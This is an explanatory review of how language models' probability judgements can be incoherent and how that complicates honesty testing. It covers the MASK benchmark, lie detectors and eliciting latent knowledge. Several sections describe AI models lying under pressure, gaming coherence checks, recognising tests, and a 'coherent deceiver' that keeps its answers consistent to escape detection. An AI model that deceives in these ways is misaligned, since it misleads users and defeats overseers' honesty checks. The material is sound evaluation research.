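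The theorem also gives no reason to think the model ever held the better set, because it applies to incoherent numbers from any source. If someone produced 0.7 and 0.6 by rolling dice, 0.55 and 0.45 would beat them by the same 0.045.

### Choosing a correction

There are many ways to make 0.7 and 0.6 coherent. The table compares three of them, using the Brier score for both answers together.

| Method | Claim | Negation | Score if true | Score if false |
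|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| Equal least squares | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Division by the sum | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.426 | 0.580 |
| Least squares, trusting the first answer three times as much | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

Equal least squares minimizes the sum of the squared changes, so it takes half of the 0.30 excess from each answer. Dividing by the sum keeps the ratio of the answers at 7 to 6. The last method weights the squared change to the first answer three times as heavily, so it takes 0.075 from the first answer and 0.225 from the second. This would make sense if the random errors in the two answers were independent and the error in the first had a third of the variance of the error in the second.

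Any coherent pair that gives the claim a probability between about 0.526 and 0.570 scores better than the original pair whether or not the claim is true, so the theorem alone is not enough to choose between the two middle rows. The last row, 0.625 and 0.375, falls outside that range and scores worse than the original pair if the claim is false. But if the score also gives errors on the first claim three times the weight, the last row scores better than the original pair in both cases.

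The result also depends on which questions the tester asked. Suppose the tester asks about the negation again in different words and gets 0.6 again. A least-squares correction that weights all three answers equally lowers the claim's probability to 0.50 instead of 0.55, although the model has given no new answer about the claim itself. For the machine part, the same method applied to all seven answers gives a probability of failure of about 0.55.

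Correcting answers a few at a time may not make the whole set coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own test, which examines claims in pairs. For example, a model might give each of three events a probability of 0.5 and be certain that exactly one event in each pair will happen. Each pair is coherent by itself. But if the first event happens and the second doesn't, the third can't differ from both, so the whole set is incoherent.

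All these corrections need an assumption about how far to trust each answer, and the numbers 0.7 and 0.6 don't provide one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast instead. In its example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one forecast must be wrong, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. If the second forecast relied on an outdated poll, that would be a reason to change it and keep the first. This is closer to how a person resolves a contradiction, but the new reasoning could produce a new opinion instead of revealing an old one.

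### Arbitrage and forecasting accuracy

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (December 2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned the sure-loss argument into a measure that increases smoothly with incoherence. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a market where a trader can move each price. The trader earns the logarithm of new price / old price for the outcome that happens, whether that is the event or its opposite. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

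For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.7 and 0.6, the trader's profit is about 0.095, and the trader's best new prices are 0.555 and 0.445, which are another possible correction. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.1 too much, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 too little, but the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

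The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models, using questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. They measured incoherence with the arbitrage measure and with a frequentist one, which compares the answers with those of a coherent forecaster whose only errors come from random sampling. Once the outcomes were known, they compared each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

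| Check | Arbitrage, market questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, market questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Claim and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The third check compares a direct answer with one recomposed from two cases, as in the machine-part example. It predicted accuracy poorly in three of the four columns. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall correlation exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. The correlation with error rates on a general knowledge test was 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

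A correlation across forecasters doesn't show that correcting a forecaster will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o mini's forecasts. For each question, a program generated related questions, collected the model's answers and replaced the original forecast with the trader's best price. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more coherent on other checks or more accurate.

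This result is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score for the whole set of related answers. A correction can improve that total while making one answer worse, and the program returned only the corrected answer to the original question.

### Agents that combine several models

Incoherence can also arise between models that are each coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studied systems that send parts of a problem to different models. In one example, four specialists each estimated the probability that the largest US stock-market launch by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no specialist knew about the other three, and their probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

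Kotawala measures incoherence as the straight-line distance from the combined answers to the nearest coherent set. The repair, called projection, moves the answers to that set. For a partition, this usually means subtracting the same amount from every probability, which would be 1.50 / 4 = 0.375 in the example. If that would make a probability negative, the method sets it to zero and adjusts the others.

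The main experiment first made each of four models' own answers coherent, then assigned linked questions to the models at random. The combined answers were incoherent for 94% of partitions, 66% of negations, 43% of "or" questions and 33% of "and" questions. A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was incoherent on 97.8% of partitions, although the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. When four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the distance remained, depending on the type of question.

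Projection improved the Brier score on negations, "and" questions and partitions, but not on "or" questions. Kotawala attributes the exception to recorded outcomes that did not fit the relation the method assumed. A correction therefore also depends on whether the tester has correctly described how the questions are related.

To estimate the practical value of projection, Kotawala simulated 1,770 bets by bettors who divided their money in proportion to the forecasts. Projection raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 nats per bet, which corresponds to a typical payoff about 12% higher. In the 1,252 bets where exactly one claim was true, the gain for these bettors was 0.168 nats. For bettors whose own rules corrected the incoherence, the gain in those bets was only 0.006, and its confidence interval included zero.

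Even the larger gain reflects more than the value of being coherent. Dividing money in proportion to the forecasts has the same effect as dividing the forecasts by their sum, so for negations and partitions the experiment compares two ways of making the forecasts coherent. If the forecasts for four outcomes are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, dividing by the sum gives the favourite 0.60, while projection gives it 0.775. On partitions, projection was better by 0.60 nats per bet, with an interval from 0.15 to 1.15, so the choice between two coherent sets can matter a great deal.

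The repaired forecasts do not seem to be anyone's belief. None of the four specialists gave them, and each answered only about its own sector. The repair takes about a millisecond and involves no language model.

### Dividing by confidence in rival answers

Dividing each probability by the sum is more likely to reveal a belief if independent evidence shows that the model inflates all the competing answers by the same factor. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, base their method, DINCO, on this idea. They suspect that a model with little information about a subject is suggestible, so that merely including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. A model with no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

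DINCO has the model generate rival answers and rate its confidence in each one separately, then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total confidence. A second model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the original. If the total is below 1, DINCO leaves the confidence unchanged, because the model may not believe any of the listed answers. DINCO then averages the result with the share of repeated replies that gave the original answer.

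DINCO reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.077 on trivia questions, 0.092 on harder factual questions and 0.055 on claims in written biographies, compared with the best alternative on each test. It did better with ten calls to the model than repeated sampling did with a hundred. In a preliminary study, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 tended to have higher total confidence on questions it got wrong, which supports the idea of suggestibility.

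The derivation assumes that the model has a coherent hidden confidence, as psychological accounts of noisy reports assume for people, and that the same factor inflates the probability of every answer in a set. Better calibration gives these assumptions some support. But dividing by the total would also improve calibration if the model had no hidden confidence and tended to accept several answers when it knew little, because a high total would then be a sign of ignorance.

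Wang and Stengel-Eskin also suggest that the two 60% answers may be rational. If the model treats a claim's appearance in a question as evidence for the claim, each answer is based on different information. The model could then have a coherent opinion for each prompt, and the corrected number would be an estimate of what it would think if nobody had mentioned a particular year.

### Training a model to be coherent

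Unlike a calculation on finished answers, training can change the answers a model gives. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (November 2026), Noh, Hong and Kang trained vision decision models, which choose between options about an image and return a probability for each. Before this training, the models often gave a combined option too low a probability. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the question offered "upper left or bottom right" as a single option, the model gave it 0.31 and chose "center".

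Across 3,427 combined options, the smallest model gave the combination a probability that was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its probabilities for the separate options. In 31% of cases, it rated the combination at least 5 points lower than the most likely option in it. The combined answers were closer to an average of the separate ones than to their sum, so they don't look like slightly distorted reports of a correct total.

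CORE trains the model on versions of each question in which the options are reordered, combined, split into groups, removed or added. The target for a combined option is the sum of its members' targets, which are weighted 70% towards the original model's answers to the separate options and 30% towards the correct answer. In the smallest model, the average disagreement between the two ways of asking fell from 14.8 points to 5.8, compared with 9.4 for the best rival method trained on the same questions. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.1%. Ordinary training on correct answers raised accuracy to 66.6% but increased the disagreement to 19.3 points.

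Several checks make it unlikely that the model learned a trivial trick. After training, it was as confident on the original questions as before. Replacing the image with a blank one reduced its accuracy by 29.5 points, so it still relied on the image. The training combined options only with the word "or", but the disagreement was also no more than 7 points when the test used "one of", "either" or "any of", and 11.7 points when it used a slash. After training on a different collection of images, the disagreement on the original test was 8.3 points.

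Noh and colleagues also trained a version without using correct answers. Its disagreement was 5.5 points, and its accuracy was 64.3%, 3.5 points above the untrained model. The only targets were the model's own answers to the separate options, so training probably raised accuracy by carrying information from those answers over to the regrouped questions.

This does not show that the model had believed its fine-grained answers all along. CORE treats those answers as the standard and changes the combined ones to match. A designer could instead have trained the fine-grained answers to fit the combined ones. That might also have produced a coherent model, though its probabilities would have been different and perhaps less accurate.

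### Whether coherence is evidence of belief

There is a good case for treating a reconciled set as the belief. When a person notices that two of their opinions conflict and settles on a third, we take the third to be their view, and often describe it as what they really thought. Reconciled probabilities can also contain information that the model's written answers lack. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that imposing the rules of probability on models' internal representations gave coherent probabilities that were more accurate than the ones the models wrote. The recovered probabilities were also better for models whose own answers were more coherent. We would expect this if the model contained a fairly coherent opinion that its written answers only partly expressed.

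The case for calling the reconciled probabilities beliefs is stronger if the model has been trained to be consistent. Children also learn from others not to contradict themselves, and we still call their later opinions beliefs. Whether the trained model holds these beliefs depends on how it now responds to questions it has not seen before. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* goes further and proposes a limit on sure losses as both a definition of understanding and a training objective.

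One argument against treating the reconciled probabilities as the model's belief is that the correction would make even probabilities chosen by rolling dice coherent and improve their total score, so neither result is evidence about the model. Only a gain beyond the guaranteed one could be evidence, and it might show only that the model's answers contained useful information. The person who settles on a third opinion also differs from the model because they accept the new opinion and act on it. If a tester calculates 0.55 and never shows it to the model, the model will answer 0.7 and 0.6 again in the next conversation.

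Training removes that objection, but once developers reward a model for passing coherence checks, passing them may show only that the training worked. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass such checks without forecasting any better, and they suggest using an adversary that keeps looking for checks the model will fail. Li and colleagues make a similar point with their system that answers 1/3 and 2/3 whatever the evidence.

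A correction made afterwards is better understood as advice about what to believe than as a report of what the model believed, because the tester chooses the weights and the model has no part in the result. Training can give a model a coherent opinion, but that opinion belongs to the trained model and is weak evidence of which answer the earlier model held. Noh and colleagues' results on new wordings are good evidence that their model learned something general about combined options. However, they measured its probabilities and not its choices, so it is not known whether those probabilities would guide its decisions.

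A fairer test of a corrected set of probabilities is whether it predicts answers that weren't used to make the correction. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, and an equal correction lowers these to 0.55 and 0.45. In many new conversations, a tester could ask how often the claim would be true in 100 similar cases, or at what price the model would insure someone for $100 against the claim being true. Answers clustered around 55 would support the equal correction, and answers around 70 would support the model's first answer. If each new question produced a different number, no correction would have identified a belief.

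## Honesty tests when the belief depends on the question

To lie is to say something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. Suppose a model tells a driver that a bridge is open. If it believes the bridge is closed, it has lied, even if the bridge has since reopened. If it wrongly believes the bridge is open, it has made a mistake but has not lied. A tester therefore has to establish what a model believes before judging whether it is honest. Many tests of truthfulness skip this step and compare the model's answers with the facts, so a model can raise its score just by knowing more.

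When a model's overall answer and its detailed answers imply different beliefs, the same statement can be honest judged against one belief and a lie judged against the other.

### How the MASK benchmark identifies a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. MASK has 1,500 items, most of them about a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A typical item works as follows:

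1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement.
2. Without the pressure, the tester asks a neutral question about the proposition three times.
3. If the proposition is a yes/no claim, the tester also asks two indirect questions, whose answers should fit the answer to the neutral one.
4. A second language model acts as a judge. It reads each reply and records which answer to the proposition the reply commits to, if any.
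5. If the neutral replies agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

MASK records "no belief" if the neutral replies conflict or the model doesn't know the answer. It also records when a model evades the question under pressure, and counts neither outcome as a lie. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all items on which the model lied.

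One type of MASK item has no belief questions, because the prompt gives the model the relevant facts and MASK treats those facts as the model's belief. These items make up 27% of the private set behind Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Its non-evasive answers matched MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

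In the original tests, Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but had lower honesty scores (rank correlation −0.60). Some later models do much better. The top score on the leaderboard is 96.3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 44.5.

Companies use such scores when deciding whether to release a model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and then released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67% on a modified version of the test and describes it as an indicator, not a pass/fail result. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90% for the next model.

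It is less clear how well a MASK score predicts deception elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often each won a game as an impostor, who has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model. The paper draws no conclusion from so few models.

### A statement that is both honest and a lie

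Suppose a company that sells machine parts uses a model to advise customers. The model reads the inspection log from the earlier example and tells a customer, "It will probably fail within a month." This statement is honest if we take the model's direct answer of 0.70 as its belief, but it is a lie if we take the recomposed answer of 0.46, which makes failure less likely than not.

MASK would almost certainly classify the statement as honest. If asked three times whether the part is more likely than not to fail, the model would answer yes each time. It would probably also give a consistent answer to an indirect question about whether the part is likely to last the month.

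Two indirect questions can catch a model that contradicts itself about a simple fact, but two questions about the faults would miss this contradiction, because it takes at least three of the six fine-grained answers to conflict with the overall answer of 0.70. For example, the model gives a worn bearing a probability of 0.5, and it gives failure a probability of 0.3 with a cracked housing and 0.1 with a blocked inlet. Even if a worn bearing always caused failure, the overall probability could be at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65.

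The problem probably affects only a minority of MASK's current items. Ren and colleagues chose undisputed facts, so a model's probability will often be close to 0 or 1. In those cases, a gap of a few percentage points, which was typical in Potash's study, will not change a yes to a no. Such gaps matter mainly for claims with probabilities near 50%, which are more common in forecasts, diagnoses and risk assessments.

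This problem can also affect questions about settled facts. In Madhwal and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one birth date for an artist when it answered directly and another when it worked in steps. If it gave the second date under pressure, MASK would count that as a lie, even though the model also gives that date without pressure.

### How missing beliefs raise the score

Because "no belief" never counts as a lie, a model can get a higher honesty score by being less consistent. If u is the share of items on which a model has no belief, and r is its rate of lying on the rest, then:

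Honesty score = 1 − (1 − u) × r

If a model has no belief on 20 items of a 100-item test and lies on 37.5% of the other 80, it tells 30 lies and scores 70%. If it has no belief on 40 items and lies at the same rate on the other 60, the expected number of lies falls to 22.5 and the score rises to 77.5%, even though the model is just as willing to lie. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not come from a test of any model.

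Scale Labs acknowledges that the score increases for models whose beliefs are unclear. It estimates that about 25% to 35% of replies are evasive or show no belief.

In the full results from Ren and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of Meta's Llama models they tested, had the highest honesty score of any model, 86.9%, because it lied on only 13.1% of items. But it was explicitly honest on just 13.9%. On the remaining 73%, it either evaded the question or had no belief. Counting only the items on which it was clearly honest or clearly lied, it lied 49% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower honesty score, 73.4%, but lied on only 36% of such items.

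Ren and colleagues anticipated this problem and rescored their models without the "no belief" items. The negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened but remained. It disappeared on a stricter measure, for which they ran each pressure prompt ten times.

In a comment on the LessWrong announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of MASK's creators defended counting evasive replies in the total, arguing that a model that always evades has told no lies of commission. The argument is reasonable for evasion, which is something the model does, but less convincing for "no belief", which means that the tester found nothing to compare the statement with.

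Simply adding recomposed answers to MASK's consistency check would make the problem worse. The machine-part item would move into the "no belief" category, and many such contradictions would raise a model's honesty score.

### Pressure that changes the role or the belief

A model can also contradict its neutral answer because it is playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with what looked like a scene from a novel, in which the agent snaps to attention and insists that every document is safe. MASK would count this as a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction and expecting the reader to know it.

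Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All but Gemma rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the person behind a MASK prompt was an AI safety researcher. But the question itself may have prompted these answers, so they do not prove that the models treated the original scenarios as fiction.

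xAI's modified test deals with role-play by not counting a reply as a lie if the model is obviously aware that it is playing a role. This avoids calling a story a lie, but the grader now has to judge what the model was aware of, which is another claim about its beliefs. The change also means that 0.67% and 1.90% cannot be compared with scores on the original MASK.

Pressure can also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters it played in MASK when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

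Other prompts seem to have less effect on belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), models played historical figures such as Charles Darwin and asserted claims that people believed at the time. The researchers probed the models' activations and found that prompting alone did little to change whether the activations represented those claims as true. So whether a prompt changes a belief probably depends on the prompt and on the claim it asks the model to accept.

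The MASK honesty benchmark assumes that a belief a language model expresses in one context still holds in another. A tester who uses a model's detailed answers to judge its overall answer makes the same assumption. Smith and colleagues point out that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but that it is not obvious from conversation alone which statement reveals its true belief.

### Telling deceit from incoherence

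Incoherence and deceit can produce the same contradiction, but incentives should affect them differently. An incoherent model contradicts itself even when it has nothing to gain, while a deceptive model's statements should change when there is a reason to mislead, and the change should serve that reason.

To tell them apart, a tester first needs to know how much the answers vary without pressure. Suppose that in 90% of separate conversations, with or without pressure, a model says the part will probably fail, and in the rest it says the opposite. If the tester asks three times without pressure, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the model will say "probably fail" every time and appear to have a firm belief. If the tester then runs the pressure prompt ten times and counts any contradiction of that belief as a lie, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of recording at least one lie, even though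 the pressure had no effect.

Ren and colleagues' stricter measure works this way. GPT-4o's rate of lying rose from 44.5% with one run to 63.0% with ten, and random variation could explain part of the rise. To find out how much, a tester would also have to run the neutral question ten times and see how often at least one answer differed from the rest.

The tester can then give the model opposite incentives. In one version, the model works for a supplier who earns a commission on every replacement, and in the other, for a manager whose bonus depends on avoiding repairs. If the model answers 0.70 in both, its detailed answers may still contradict that figure, but there is no sign of dishonesty. If it answers 0.85 for the supplier and 0.40 for the manager, the incentive is affecting its answer.

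Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a set of sycophantic lies in a similar way in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the same questions again with a biography of a user who favoured a particular answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Each pair had the same question and biography but a different preferred answer.

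But those biographies described the user as an expert, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that switched its answer may have sincerely changed its mind. A test should therefore use incentives that carry no information about the claim. For example, a commission for the supplier gives the model a reason to exaggerate but is not evidence about the state of the bearing.

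Finally, the tester should ask for the overall and detailed answers, with and without pressure, each in its own copy of the conversation. The table shows what different explanations predict when the supplier wants to sell a replacement. Each number is a predicted average over many conversations.

| Explanation | Neutral direct | Neutral recomposed | Direct under pressure | Recomposed under pressure |
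|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence without deceit | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| A lie about the overall risk only | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| A coherent lie or a sincere change of mind | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A tester needs the neutral answers to tell the first two rows apart, because the answers under pressure look the same in both. In the first row, the gap already exists in the neutral answers.

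A model can be both incoherent and deceptive. If its direct answer rose from 0.70 to 0.90 under pressure while its recomposed answer stayed at 0.46, only the rise of 0.20 would be evidence of deceit. The gap of 0.24 that existed before the pressure would still be incoherence.

### Deceivers whose answers fit together

One objection is that a capable deceiver would not make the mistake in the second row. To support a false answer of 0.70, it could exaggerate the risk from each fault until the recomposed answer was also 0.70. It would not need to remember its earlier answers, because every conversation contains the same inspection log, from which it could work out the same exaggeration each time.

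The model would then fit the third row, but so would a model that had sincerely changed its mind. More questions of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Smith and colleagues note that interrogation may fail because a model sustaining a lie will also lie when asked follow-up questions.

A deceptive model could also give false answers to the neutral questions. If it recognised the test, or had a lasting reason to exaggerate the risk, it could answer 0.70 at both levels, with and without pressure, while believing 0.46. MASK would then classify the belief as stable and the statement as honest, and so would a version of MASK that checked recomposed answers.

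Coherent answers therefore don't rule out lying. If a model's detailed answers contradict its overall answer only under pressure, that is evidence of deceit. Finding no such contradiction is weak evidence of honesty, and it becomes weaker as models get better at lying consistently.

To catch a coherent deceiver, a tester needs evidence that the deceiver does not control. If maintenance records show that 30% of parts with a cracked housing fail within a month, a model's stated 0.7 probability of such a failure is suspicious, especially if the model has seen the records. The model's written reasoning or its decisions may also point to a different probability from the one it states.

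### Checking the belief before testing a lie detector

Researchers who build lie detectors face the same problem, because they need examples in which a model is definitely lying. They often train a model to deny something and then test whether a detector flags the denial. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to behave deceptively and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

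Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own. Some, for example, acted as if the user was female but denied having any idea of the user's gender. The researchers kept a denial as an example of lying only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They had also trained the models on written reasoning, so this could have been another learned habit. To check, they added tasks unlike those in the training, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The version of this model based on Qwen 3.5 27B showed the trained belief in 60% of the new cases, and the version based on Qwen 3.6 27B showed it in 78%. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because the belief was relevant to the tasks but not needed to complete them.

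Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. Three detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

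Cooney and colleagues call this circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. Their examples can therefore include only lies that someone can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Their methods would treat the machine part in different ways. For instructed lies, they kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally. Under the same rule, a tester would compare the direct answer with the correct one and ignore the faults. For the trained models, they would use the written reasoning to decide whether a statement was a lie. If the model calculated 0.46 and then said "It will probably fail", they would count the statement as a lie. If the reasoning gave no sign of a contrary belief, they would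 drop the example. They also recommend checking uncertain beliefs in several contexts. A tester who counted questions about the faults as another context would find the conflict and have to leave the item out.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, solve the problem of role-play with a definition. A model's default belief is the position that its ordinary assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. They checked this by asking each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." A statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie even if it fits the character the model is playing. They adopt this definition for safety reasons, because a false claim can mislead a user whether or not the model is in character.

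Cooney and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, which each answered as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many detectors failed when the true and false replies both followed the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the score of their own activation-based detector fell from 0.90 to 0.33, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually ranked the two kinds of reply in the wrong order.

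For the machine part, five neutral answers of "more likely than not" would establish a default belief that the part will probably fail, and the statement to the customer would be honest. But von Klinski and colleagues also discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, so they would drop this item if the correct probability was 0.46. If it was 0.70, the item would stay, and the test would not show that the model's detailed answers implied something else.

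The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it settles the conflict only because the tester chooses which question to ask. A tester could instead ask the ordinary assistant about each fault five times. The answers would be equally consistent and free of incentives, and they would imply a 0.46 probability of failure. The model would then have two default beliefs about whether the part will probably fail.

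Sturgeon and colleagues ran tests that come closer to showing which of the two answers the model relies on. Besides using probes, they challenged a model's false claims to see whether it would defend them, and asked further questions whose answers depended on those claims. For the machine part, a tester could ask whether the customer should keep a spare in stock and see which probability the model used in its reasoning.

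Probe readings do not always match how often a model defends false claims. After training that gave it a historical character, Llama 3.3 70B defended that character's false beliefs 62% of the time. After different training that made it broadly misaligned, it defended a mixed set of false claims 56% of the time. Yet the probe readings moved by only 0.12 under the character training, compared with 0.28 for the historical falsehoods that shifted most under the misalignment training. The comparison is rough because the claims differed, but it suggests that a model can defend a claim firmly without representing it as true to the same degree.

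### What an honesty test should report

A tester should call a statement a lie only if it contradicts both the direct answer and the recomposed answer, and both answers are stable when the model has no incentive to mislead. If the two answers support opposite verdicts, the tester should report the item as a conflict rather than count it as honest, a lie or "no belief".

The test also has to report how many conflicts there were, because otherwise an incoherent model could hide its lies among them. Here is an invented result for 100 items:

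| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| The statement agrees with both neutral answers | 36 |
| The statement contradicts both neutral answers | 24 |
| The neutral answers support opposite verdicts | 25 |
| The model gives no stable neutral answer | 5 |
| The model evades the question under pressure | 10 |

The model lied on 24 of the 60 items where its belief was clear, or 40%. On each of the 25 conflicts, its statement must contradict exactly one of the two neutral answers. If it contradicts the direct answer on 10 and the recomposed answer on 15, a tester who trusts the direct answers would count 34 lies in 85 items, or 40%, and one who trusts the recomposed answers would count 39, or 46%. The report should give both figures, and it should rank one model as more honest than another only if both methods give the same ranking.

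A model might normally say the part will probably fail but tell the cost-cutting manager that it will probably be fine. The second statement fits the model's recomposed answer of 0.46, so the test cannot classify it as a lie, even though the model changed its statement because of who was asking. A test should therefore also report how often the model changes its statements in the direction of an incentive. Testers can measure this without deciding what the model believes.

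## Methods that use consistency to find what a model knows

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. If developers reward the system for answers that a human judge accepts, it may learn to predict the judge's opinion instead of reporting what it knows.

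In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a system that checks computer code to illustrate the problem. Suppose an engineer labels short programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. A system that learned to report faults and one that learned to predict the engineer's labels would score equally well on these programs. They would disagree about a program whose fault is too subtle for the engineer to find, and developers most need an honest answer about such programs.

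The problem assumes that the system knows something it can report. This is plausible for a definite fault in a program. It is less clear for the machine part, where the model gives a 0.70 probability of failure when asked directly, but its detailed answers imply 0.46. Asking the model to report what it knows does not determine which number it should give.

Some researchers have tried to find what a model believes without simply accepting its stated answers. They search its activations, or its possible answers, for a set of judgements that are consistent with each other, as beliefs should be. These methods are attractive because nobody needs to know the right answers in advance.

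### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Write pairs that each contain a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at its last token in one layer.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, with a penalty unless the two numbers for each pair add up to about 1 and are far apart.

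The probe receives no information about which statements are true. If its outputs for a statement and its negation are p⁺ and p⁻, the penalty, or loss, for the pair is:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss. The second is the confidence loss, which is needed because a probe that gave every sentence a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly consistent.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
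|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Moving from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss however uncertain the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, conclude that the outputs cannot be the model's credences. At best, the outputs show which claims the model treats as true. That would still be useful for the machine part, because 0.70 and 0.46 are on opposite sides of 0.5.

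Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, slightly higher than the accuracy of the answers the models gave when asked. The best model, UnifiedQA, reached 84.8%. GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as the GPT and Llama families, reached 62.1%.

### Why many features besides truth are consistent

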